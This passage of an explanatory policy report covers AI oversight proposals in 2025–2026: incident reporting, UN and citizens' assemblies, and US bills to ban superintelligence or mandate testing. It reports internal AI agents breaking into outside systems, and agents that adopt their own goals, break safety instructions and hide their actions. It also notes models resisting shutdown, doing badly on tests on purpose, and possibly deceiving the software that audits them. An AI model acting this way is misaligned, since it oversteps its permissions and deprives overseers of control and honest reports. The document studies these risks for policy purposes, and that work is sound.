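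New powers would have limits too. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a British or Australian regulator would struggle to enforce an order against them. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Stopping a dangerous closed model might therefore give a government only several months before a similar one became freely available. That could still be enough time to fix many of the vulnerabilities such a model would exploit.

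### What an overseer would need

The most obvious gap is incident reporting. A developer should have to send a short notice soon after discovering that an agent has entered someone else's system, and a fuller report once it knows more. Both should go to an office staffed every day by people who can understand them. The law would also need to cover near misses, since an agent that almost escapes could reveal the same weakness as one that does.

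Britain has taken some steps towards this. In October the government said it would look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment to its cyber security bill to help it learn how AI incidents happen. The details will depend on later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

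A reporting requirement could also fail by being too broad, such as if developers had to report every odd thing an agent did. OpenAI's review alone covered billions of runs. Legislators could limit the duty to cases where an agent gets around a security barrier, affects an outside system or hides what it has done. The receiving office would also need the power to ask follow-up questions and see the logs, or companies could satisfy the law with a few vague paragraphs.

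Access to internal models matters just as much. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the Hugging Face attack involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. Testing only finished products would have missed the conditions in which both break-ins happened. Inspectors would need to see how a company runs its agents during training, including what they can reach on the internet and who monitors them.

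An overseer needs its own technical staff, because if a company and an inspector disagree about whether a model is safe, someone in government has to be able to design a test, run it and explain the result to a minister. The staff would also have to keep learning. Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, an expert who left an AI company two years ago would have missed nearly five doublings.

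Some of these people should have security clearance. They will learn about unfixed vulnerabilities, and they may need to compare what a model can do with what intelligence agencies know about likely attackers. Clearance would also weaken a company's argument for withholding evidence, since officials who revealed secrets could go to prison. But the checks can take months, so a new office would have to start them early or borrow people who already have clearance.

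Attracting these specialists may be the hardest part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies. It could offer early access to frontier models and a chance to influence policy. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, but not all of them will be able to offer these benefits. A legislature can help by exempting technical posts from normal public pay scales.

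Governments can also borrow staff from AI companies. Australia's official review recommended exploring secondments and exchanges with frontier developers. This is a quick way to learn how the companies work, but it risks regulatory capture. In September Onwurah complained about a similar conflict of interest in Britain. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. An AI office could ban staff from working on their former employer's models and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected, though it would probably have to pay them more.

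The American centre does not have the money to do much of this. If a specialist cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the centre's maximum budget for 2026 would cover 20 people and leave nothing for computing. The $20 million in the House bill would cover 40. Obernolte's $100 million would be enough for a serious testing programme, but the committee postponed decisions on that funding and on the limit on how many experts the centre could hire.

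## 2022–2026: proposals for international and citizens' assemblies on artificial general intelligence

Some people who want an "assembly" on AGI mean the United Nations General Assembly, where 193 countries have one vote each, while others mean a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery. Both groups want to give a say to people outside the few companies and governments that control frontier AI. The UN now has a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI, and citizens' assemblies have advised on several narrower AI questions. Neither kind of assembly had made a binding rule about AGI by December 2026.

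### The Millennium Project's plan

Jerome Glenn has led the campaign for UN action on AGI. He is chief executive of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers with more than 70 local groups. In an early paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he warned that countries might need ten, twenty or more years to agree on a treaty, about as long as some experts thought AGI would take. By September 2023, some experts expected AGI within three to five years. In *Anticipatory Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2023) now thought that countries could reach agreements and start carrying them out in about the same time. This was optimistic, since treaties had not become quicker to negotiate.

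Under the plan, a developer would have to prove to a national regulator that its AGI was safe before getting a licence. A UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure, and a UN convention would set the common rules. Software built into the AGI would then audit it continuously, because a system that rewrites its own code could change after passing a test. If the AGI broke a rule, the software would shut it down. If the shutdown failed, the software would alert the user, then the national regulator and finally the UN agency.

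The built-in audit is probably the weakest part, because a system that can rewrite its own code might also be able to change or deceive the software that audits it. The early paper also described Interpol freezing an unlicensed AGI, but Interpol mostly helps national police forces cooperate and has no power to shut down anyone's computers.

Glenn presented the plan in 2023 to a summit of parliamentary committees for the future, a type that Finland created in 1993. The committees were to hold hearings on AGI, coordinate their draft laws with the UN and propose a General Assembly resolution to create the convention and the agency. But only governments can put a resolution to the General Assembly, so a committee would first have to persuade its foreign ministry. Committees that do not handle bills, such as Finland's, would also have to leave the licensing law to others.

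Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union form a committee with AGI experts to write a model licensing law that any country could adapt. The model law could help small parliaments with few technical staff, although the union cannot require any parliament to pass it.

Glenn also chaired a panel of AGI experts that reported in May 2025. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both testified to the US Senate in 2023. The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, an observatory to warn governments about new developments, an international system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly convened the panel, but the panel was less official than that name suggests, because the council consists of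 former presidents, who no longer run the General Assembly (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*).

In September 2025 Glenn met members of the council in New York and began arranging briefings for UN member states, according to Glenn's *Mini Trip Report* (2025). In May 2026 Glenn was still looking for member states to request the special session.

### What the Delphi study found

The Millennium Project had tested some of these ideas in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can read each other's answers and revise their own. It first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts. Then, between 15 November and 31 December 2023, it asked a wider group to rate possible rules and institutions.

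The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but only 229 answered at least one question. Its later *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people assessed the proposals, a figure that seems to include people who only looked.

The organisers recruited participants largely through their own network. About 39% were from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Participants included Russell, diplomats, consultants, futurists and two science fiction writers. Between 179 and 190 people rated each of five models for governing AGI.

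| Model | Effectiveness high or very high | Effectiveness low or very low | One participant's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, helped by narrow AI systems | 51% | 19% | Narrow AI could not judge whether an AGI had broken an ethical principle |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some work with existing international bodies | 47% | 25% | AGI would be harder to inspect than weapons, which are already hard to control |
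| AGI that emerges from many developers and has no owner | 45% | 25% | Nobody would be accountable |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% | Companies would lose profits and governments would have to hand over their own systems |
| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and one for AGI | 41% | 26% | The divisions would argue over which systems belonged to which |

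The study did not find a clear winner. Each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points even in a random sample of this size, and these participants were volunteers. More than 40% thought it would be effective to lock the best chips in supervised centres, and more than 40% thought the same of a nearly opposite policy, AGI that nobody owned.

The main problem is that a Delphi survey measures what people expect, and a larger study would not have solved this. No country has tried any of the five models. Participants rated short descriptions that left out the budget, the voting rules and any way of getting the United States and China to join. Some of the answers also call for caution. About 60% gave a very high rating to making AGI obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov's own stories show how the laws fail. Only 39% gave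 one of the top two scores to national licensing, which is central to Glenn's plan.

The comments may be more useful than the ratings. Several participants pointed out that the rules would cover only non-military AGI, and one expected military research to produce AGI first. Others doubted that the UN could enforce anything, given its record on nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases.

The fifth model also shows how quickly definitions can become outdated. It classified frontier models as narrow AI, so the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 might have fallen under its narrow-AI division. By May 2026, Glenn was describing an early stage of AGI that some people thought had already arrived.

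### What the UN has created

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can license a model, inspect a company or order it to stop.

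The UN scientific panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas that include security, the economy and human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. They presented their findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

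Governments have less control over the UN's AI panel than over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports take six or seven years. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel worked, but richer countries strongly opposed this. The compromise was a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would write its own rules.

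The panel's independence helps it work quickly but gives governments less reason to feel that the conclusions are theirs. Companies could also have some influence, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

The panel has no working group on AGI. In a comment that Glenn quoted in May 2026, Bengio said most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but leave out the possibility that people lose control of AI. Some of the resistance came from members with industry ties, and some from ordinary academics.

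The summer's incidents seem to have changed this. On 21 September the panel published its first short brief, on the Hugging Face attack and the risk of losing control of AI. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

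The brief came out about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is very fast for the UN. However, the panel's job is to review other people's research, and it cannot demand OpenAI's logs. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### Taiwan asks 447 people about deepfakes

Taiwan probably has the clearest example of a citizens' assembly influencing a law on AI. In early 2024, scammers were using deepfakes of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to advertise fake investments. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, wanted to stop them without censoring the internet.

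The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website. Tang gave the number as 100,000 in *Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025). Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who matched the population's demographics. They met online in 44 rooms of about ten people. According to Tang, an AI system ran the discussions, but participants had to convince the others in their room before an idea could go further. Another AI tool combined the rooms' proposals the same day.

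The assembly agreed on three measures. Platforms should label advertisements as probable scams unless the person shown had digitally signed them, and should compensate anyone who lost money to an unsigned deepfake. The government should slow connections to any platform that refused to comply. About 85% of participants supported the package. The assembly met in March, and although no party had a majority, the legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and one on fraud in July.

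Most of this account comes from Tang, who has an interest in the assembly looking successful. The 85% figure measures how many people agreed at the end, not how many had changed their minds. But the laws passed quickly, and the assembly probably made it easier for rival parties to support them. It helped that the question was narrow, the harm was obvious and a minister was waiting for the answer. The residents who reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had similar advantages. Whether to pause frontier AI would be a much more divisive question.

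### Measuring whether discussion changes minds

A deliberative poll is a better way to find out whether discussion changes people's views. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. A control group answers the survey questions without taking part in the discussions. If only the participants' views change, the discussions are the likely cause.

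In October 2025 Stanford University ran a poll of this kind on Colorado's AI law. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that build or use AI systems, and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. The law concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI, so the results are weak evidence of what the public would want for AGI. Legislators had no duty to respond, because a university organised the poll.

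EPFL, Switzerland's federal technology institute in Lausanne, held a smaller assembly. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, according to the EPFL AI Center. The organisers surveyed 734 residents and chose 40 people for the assembly. The members made 20 proposals on subjects such as privacy, transparency and human control, according to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The centre hoped policymakers would use the proposals as a guide, but nobody had promised to adopt them.

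### Plans for a global citizens' assembly

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, proposed a worldwide public consultation on AI governance in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In the first stage, huge numbers of people would give their views through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, producing a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then revise the draft in live online discussions. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, followed by a global one that the UN would convene.

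The first stage would be fast because each of the main chatbots has roughly a billion users. But chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and the companies would be running a consultation about how to govern themselves. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that AI models often held more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared. Landemore accepts these problems and expects the later stages to correct them, which could happen only if those stages took place.

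AI companies have asked the public for advice before. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a model, and training on those principles made the model less biased in some areas. But a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang suggest that a global assembly could help slow the AI race, which they compare to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters leave only when they stop trusting the others. AI companies have promised to let independent evaluators in, but a rival government may not believe evaluators the companies engaged. A citizens' assembly independent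 of companies and governments could be a more trusted witness.

This argument holds only if the US and Chinese governments both prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If either believes that the first superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance, it has a reason to race even when it fully trusts the other to slow down, so a witness would not help. The assembly would also have to rely on experts to tell it whether a company was keeping its promise.

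### Legitimacy against speed, enforcement and secrecy

The UN has a strong claim to legitimacy because AGI could affect every country, and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. However, many of the governments with a vote were not freely elected. A citizens' assembly represents people more directly, but only those willing to take part. If a fair global lottery chose 1,000 members, only about 40 would be American, and the US Congress would be unlikely to accept the assembly's decision about American companies.

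Both kinds of assembly are slow compared with AI development. Countries agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024, but it first met about 18 months later, and it can only give advice. A treaty with inspections would almost certainly take longer. France's citizens' convention on climate met for seven long weekends, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery. An assembly on that schedule could advise on a law, but it would be too slow to decide whether to stop an AI agent that is breaking into computers.

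Enforcement is a harder problem for the UN. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind countries, and a convention would bind only those that ratified it. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes one way to give a citizens' assembly some power without a treaty or a new regulator. A council chosen by lottery would select several acceptable constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to adopt one to win federal contracts.

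Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. Governments are unlikely to share unfixed software vulnerabilities or details of military systems with 193 delegations or with hundreds of people picked at random. Giving security clearance to only a few members would weaken the main reason for having an assembly.

Citizens' assemblies seem better suited to questions that do not depend on secret information, such as how much risk the public will accept in return for faster medical research, or which decisions AI should never make. In June 2026, a group of British researchers and practitioners proposed a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. A parliament could strengthen such an assembly by promising to debate and vote on each recommendation by a fixed date. The parliament would need to replace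 the assembly's members regularly, because companies would otherwise soon learn whom to lobby.

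## 2025–2026: bills for a federal AI department, office or commission

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, create a cabinet Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until the department wrote rules. It is the strongest of several proposals in Congress since the agency bills of 2023 expired. Others would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, an office in the Commerce Department or an advisory commission. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire.

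### A department, a ban and a pause

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their plan on 3 September. The announcement mentioned that summer's attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the plan, describes a department that would monitor frontier models at every stage of their life. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or attacking computers without permission, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

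Monitoring at every stage would fill an important gap, because both break-ins of 2026 involved systems that OpenAI was using internally. The president would nominate the secretary and the Senate would have to confirm the choice, as with any cabinet department. The summary does not cover how many specialists the department would employ, what it would pay them or what would happen to state AI laws.

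*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same threshold to decide which models need extra safety measures, not which work must stop. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that much computing, so the pause would affect many models well behind the frontier.

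The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This could give a few politicians a lot of control over its length. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, and senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary. Something like this happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. Republican senators blocked its first nominee for director, and without a director it could not use some of its powers over lenders that were not banks. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would avoid this problem but might end the pause before any rules were ready.

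After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This goes further than the licensing Sam Altman recommended in 2023, because the department would see a company's plans before the model existed.

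A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced closure of the business. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a common standard in criminal law, and a developer who ignored clear signs of danger might deserve punishment, but the standard would be hard to apply fairly if engineers could not tell in advance which systems the law prohibited.

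The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. They worry that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited.

### Support and opposition

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. The endorsers were supporting a law that could stop their own employers' main projects, though their endorsements do not show what most employees think.

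Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, still wanted one but opposed this bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary until people understood regulation and alignment much better. He objected to a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

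The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that September that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders was also thinking about the coming elections, and said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

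Democrats then won both chambers, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans. The first bill is not much help in drafting this one, since it uses that term only once and never defines it, according to Reason.

### The definition of superintelligence, clause by clause

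The sponsors' September summary gives two separate definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that show, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Without the words about easy modification, a developer might avoid the ban by removing one tool or adding a filter that anyone could take off. But the law would have to define "easily". Developers often find that an existing model can do much more with better instructions or more time to work, so a model might become illegal months after release without anyone having changed it.

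The summary's phrase "match or exceed" makes its definition of superintelligence broader than usual. A system that only matched people across most intellectual tasks would be AGI, so a ban using this definition would cover AGI too. The later bill may be narrower. Stan describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also refers to a system that exceeds human ability.

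A larger problem is that the phrase "human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans. The best models already outperform the average adult on a very wide range of written tasks, so the ban might apply immediately if a court used the average adult as the standard. If it compared the models with leading specialists in each field, developers would have more time, though perhaps not much more.

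Changing "a broad range" of tasks to "most" makes the definition stricter, but someone still has to decide which tasks to count and how to divide them, since writing a contract could be one task or twenty. A regulator could publish a fixed set of tests so that developers know what to avoid. But developers could then train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might learn to do so itself.

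The second definition covers a system that is dangerous without being good at most things, which seems sensible because a system would not need broad ability to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors could not test the full ability and would have to infer it from smaller experiments. Whether a system qualifies might also depend on what it could access, such as money, laboratories or military networks. The summary gives "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, which could cover a very effective propaganda system.

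Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used some of the same language in a bill a year earlier, but with very different effects.

| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | A broad range of tasks in the summary; most tasks in the bill | Matches or exceeds people in most tasks |
| Working alone for long periods | Not required | Required |
| Ability to change itself and escape control | Not required, though self-modification is on a separate list of banned traits | Required, at least as a possibility |
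| Ability to disempower humanity | Enough by itself | Not a separate test |
| Consequence | A ban, with prison for violations | Officials study the risk and propose options to Congress |

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition requires all three of its conditions, so fewer systems would meet it. Vague wording also matters less in their definition, because nobody would go to prison over it. Much more depends on Sanders and Casar's definition because it is tied to criminal penalties, and it would be safer to let experts set measurable limits before those penalties began.

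### Whether the ban would cover today's models

The strongest argument that the bill covers present systems is that it also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company.

The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. METR's November assessment found that AI's help with research probably explained most of Anthropic's faster progress, which also makes it hard to argue that no current model has this trait. Whether that acceleration counts as great is debatable, but under the bill, automating the research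 would also be enough.

Another trait is getting around restrictions to hack into computers, which OpenAI's agents did in both break-ins. Roll Call reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to one of its models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make such weapons. The deception test is even easier to meet, since a model that bluffs well in a card game deceives its opponent. Self-modification could mean that a system retrains itself, or just that it edits the instructions it will follow later, as many agents can.

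The criticism therefore seems largely right. On a plain reading, the ban would cover leading models that people already use, and probably some older ones. It would also go further than the pause, which applies to developing advanced systems and ends once the department has its rules. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, but the systems most likely to produce them are likely to have at least one of the traits.

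The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover dangerous models now, because a law that took effect only once superintelligence existed might come too late. In their summary, they also expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model after fixing it. This could work for a tendency to resist shutdown. Removing a model's ability to help with AI research would be much harder, because that ability consists mostly of programming, mathematics and planning, which customers want for other reasons.

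A narrower law could set a measurable level for each trait. It might ban systems that complete most of a laboratory's research without human help, and let the regulator adjust the details. Measurable levels would also help Casar's skinny bill. If Congress defined recursive self-improvement as strictly as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with no human involvement, a company could avoid the ban by keeping one person in the process, but if Congress used the words "greatly accelerate", the ban might apply from the first day.

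### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, if asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

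The bill does not require approval before release, although Reason (2025) described the programme as testing and approval. A developer could release a system as long as it took part in the programme and supplied what the secretary asked for. The programme would give the developer a report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but no clause would stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), which is a fair description in this respect.

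The bill would give officials broad power to demand information. They could examine a model's weights and training data instead of relying on the company's descriptions. This access would have been very useful to a British or Australian committee investigating OpenAI in 2026. The bill also calls for testing by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, assessments by independent outsiders. It does not authorise a budget or create special pay for these experts.

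The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system, so its ban on deployment would not apply to a model that a developer kept for its own staff. The developer would still have to take part in the programme, and officials might learn about the danger that way, but the bill gives them no power to stop a training run. This weakness was easier to overlook in 2025, before internal agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

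The programme would study a very broad range of incidents. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope, which covers both the Medicare breach and a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Officials would have to choose which cases deserved attention. The list also includes serious harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, and studying these would require economists and lawyers as well as AI specialists.

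Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to cover licensing, the monitoring of computing hardware, and whether the government needed a new office or agency. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also develop options for managing it, "including potential nationalization", which Reason magazine found ominous. But the bill would not let the secretary take over a company, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could.

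The secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would keep a major decision with elected legislators, but it would also make the threshold almost as hard to change as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, even as developers got more capability from the same computing power. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

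The bill has no clause overriding state law, so states could generally keep their own rules. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no further action by June 2026. Ted Cruz, who chairs that committee, has opposed new AI regulators.

### Smaller offices and private verifiers

Several proposals would use the Commerce Department, which already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A bipartisan group of senators introduced an earlier one, U.S. Congress' *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, shortly before that Congress ended in January 2025. The office would have reviewed the most capable models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

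In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It has a section on the existing centre and defines terms such as catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same terms and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

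The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. Many groups found something to object to because it covered workforce policy, education and research as well as catastrophic risk. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, from November 2026, would instead put an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

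The Obernolte–Trahan draft also defines independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI developers. Under a similar proposal in California, SB 813, the state would designate organisations to assess developers' safety. An early version of the bill would also have given certified developers some protection if people sued them for harm.

Private verifiers could help with recruitment, because they could pay more than the government and several could start work at once. But if developers can choose and pay their own verifier, a lenient one may get more customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' products. California could reduce the risk by assigning verifiers to companies, or by charging developers a fee and paying the verifiers itself. It would also need enough experts of its own to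 notice poor work by verifiers.

State laws like these would affect any federal bill. Companies generally want one national set of rules, while many state officials do not want Congress to override existing protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. A federal office that could only run voluntary tests would be a poor replacement for a state law that requires incident reports. Congress could solve this by overriding state rules only where the federal ones were at least as strong.

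### Advice and voluntary guidelines

Cruz and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, have proposed a commission to advise on the ethics of AI. Such a commission would have no power over companies, but it could affect policy if officials had to respond to its recommendations. Without that requirement, it would be much easier to ignore. In 1974 Congress created a national commission on the ethics of research on people. The health secretary had to respond publicly to its recommendations, and the government later based many of its research rules on them.

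The Stop Rogue AI Act is also fairly weak. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced it on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines on how organisations can safely use AI agents, according to Common Dreams. The guidelines would be voluntary, but they could still help a hospital or bank that wants to use agents carefully, and Congress might find them easier to agree on than a ban.

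### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

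This position is more specific than the one Amodei took before the Senate in 2023. The 90-day wait resembles the delays that Congress imposed on the Atomic Energy Commission. It would give evaluators time to study a model before that model influenced its successor. The wait would work only if evaluators could extend it, since a company could otherwise do nothing for 90 days and then continue. Congress would also have to define a "much stronger" model, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

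Amodei's plan would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build stronger ones, but would require checks and delays between successive systems. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit any system capable of it. Which approach is better depends mainly on whether evaluators can reliably tell within two or three months whether a model is dangerous. If they can, the ban gives up a lot of useful research for little extra safety; otherwise, Amodei's delays may only postpone a bad outcome slightly.

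Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic can pay for risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. It also employs many of the people who know how to do them, so the government might copy Anthropic's methods or hire its staff. And a moderate law could reduce support for a ban, and a ban would be worse for Anthropic's business.

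But parts of the plan do not fit this explanation well. The plan targets frontier developers, not most small companies. The wait would probably hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. It is also odd for a company trying to control its regulator to ask the government to take the power to block its training runs. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Sacks could take that as evidence that the biggest companies want to protect themselves as a group, although they would all have to accept the same limits.

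The charge of capture is harder to judge without a full bill, because much depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can later work for the companies they inspected. Capture is a real risk of Amodei's plan, but also of the current system, since companies already have a lot of control over what officials see when testing is voluntary.

### How to choose between a department, an office and a commission

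The bills differ partly over which kind of body should do the work. An office inside an existing department is usually the fastest to set up because it can use that department's buildings, lawyers and hiring staff. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's 90-day deadline is ambitious but possible for a small testing team.

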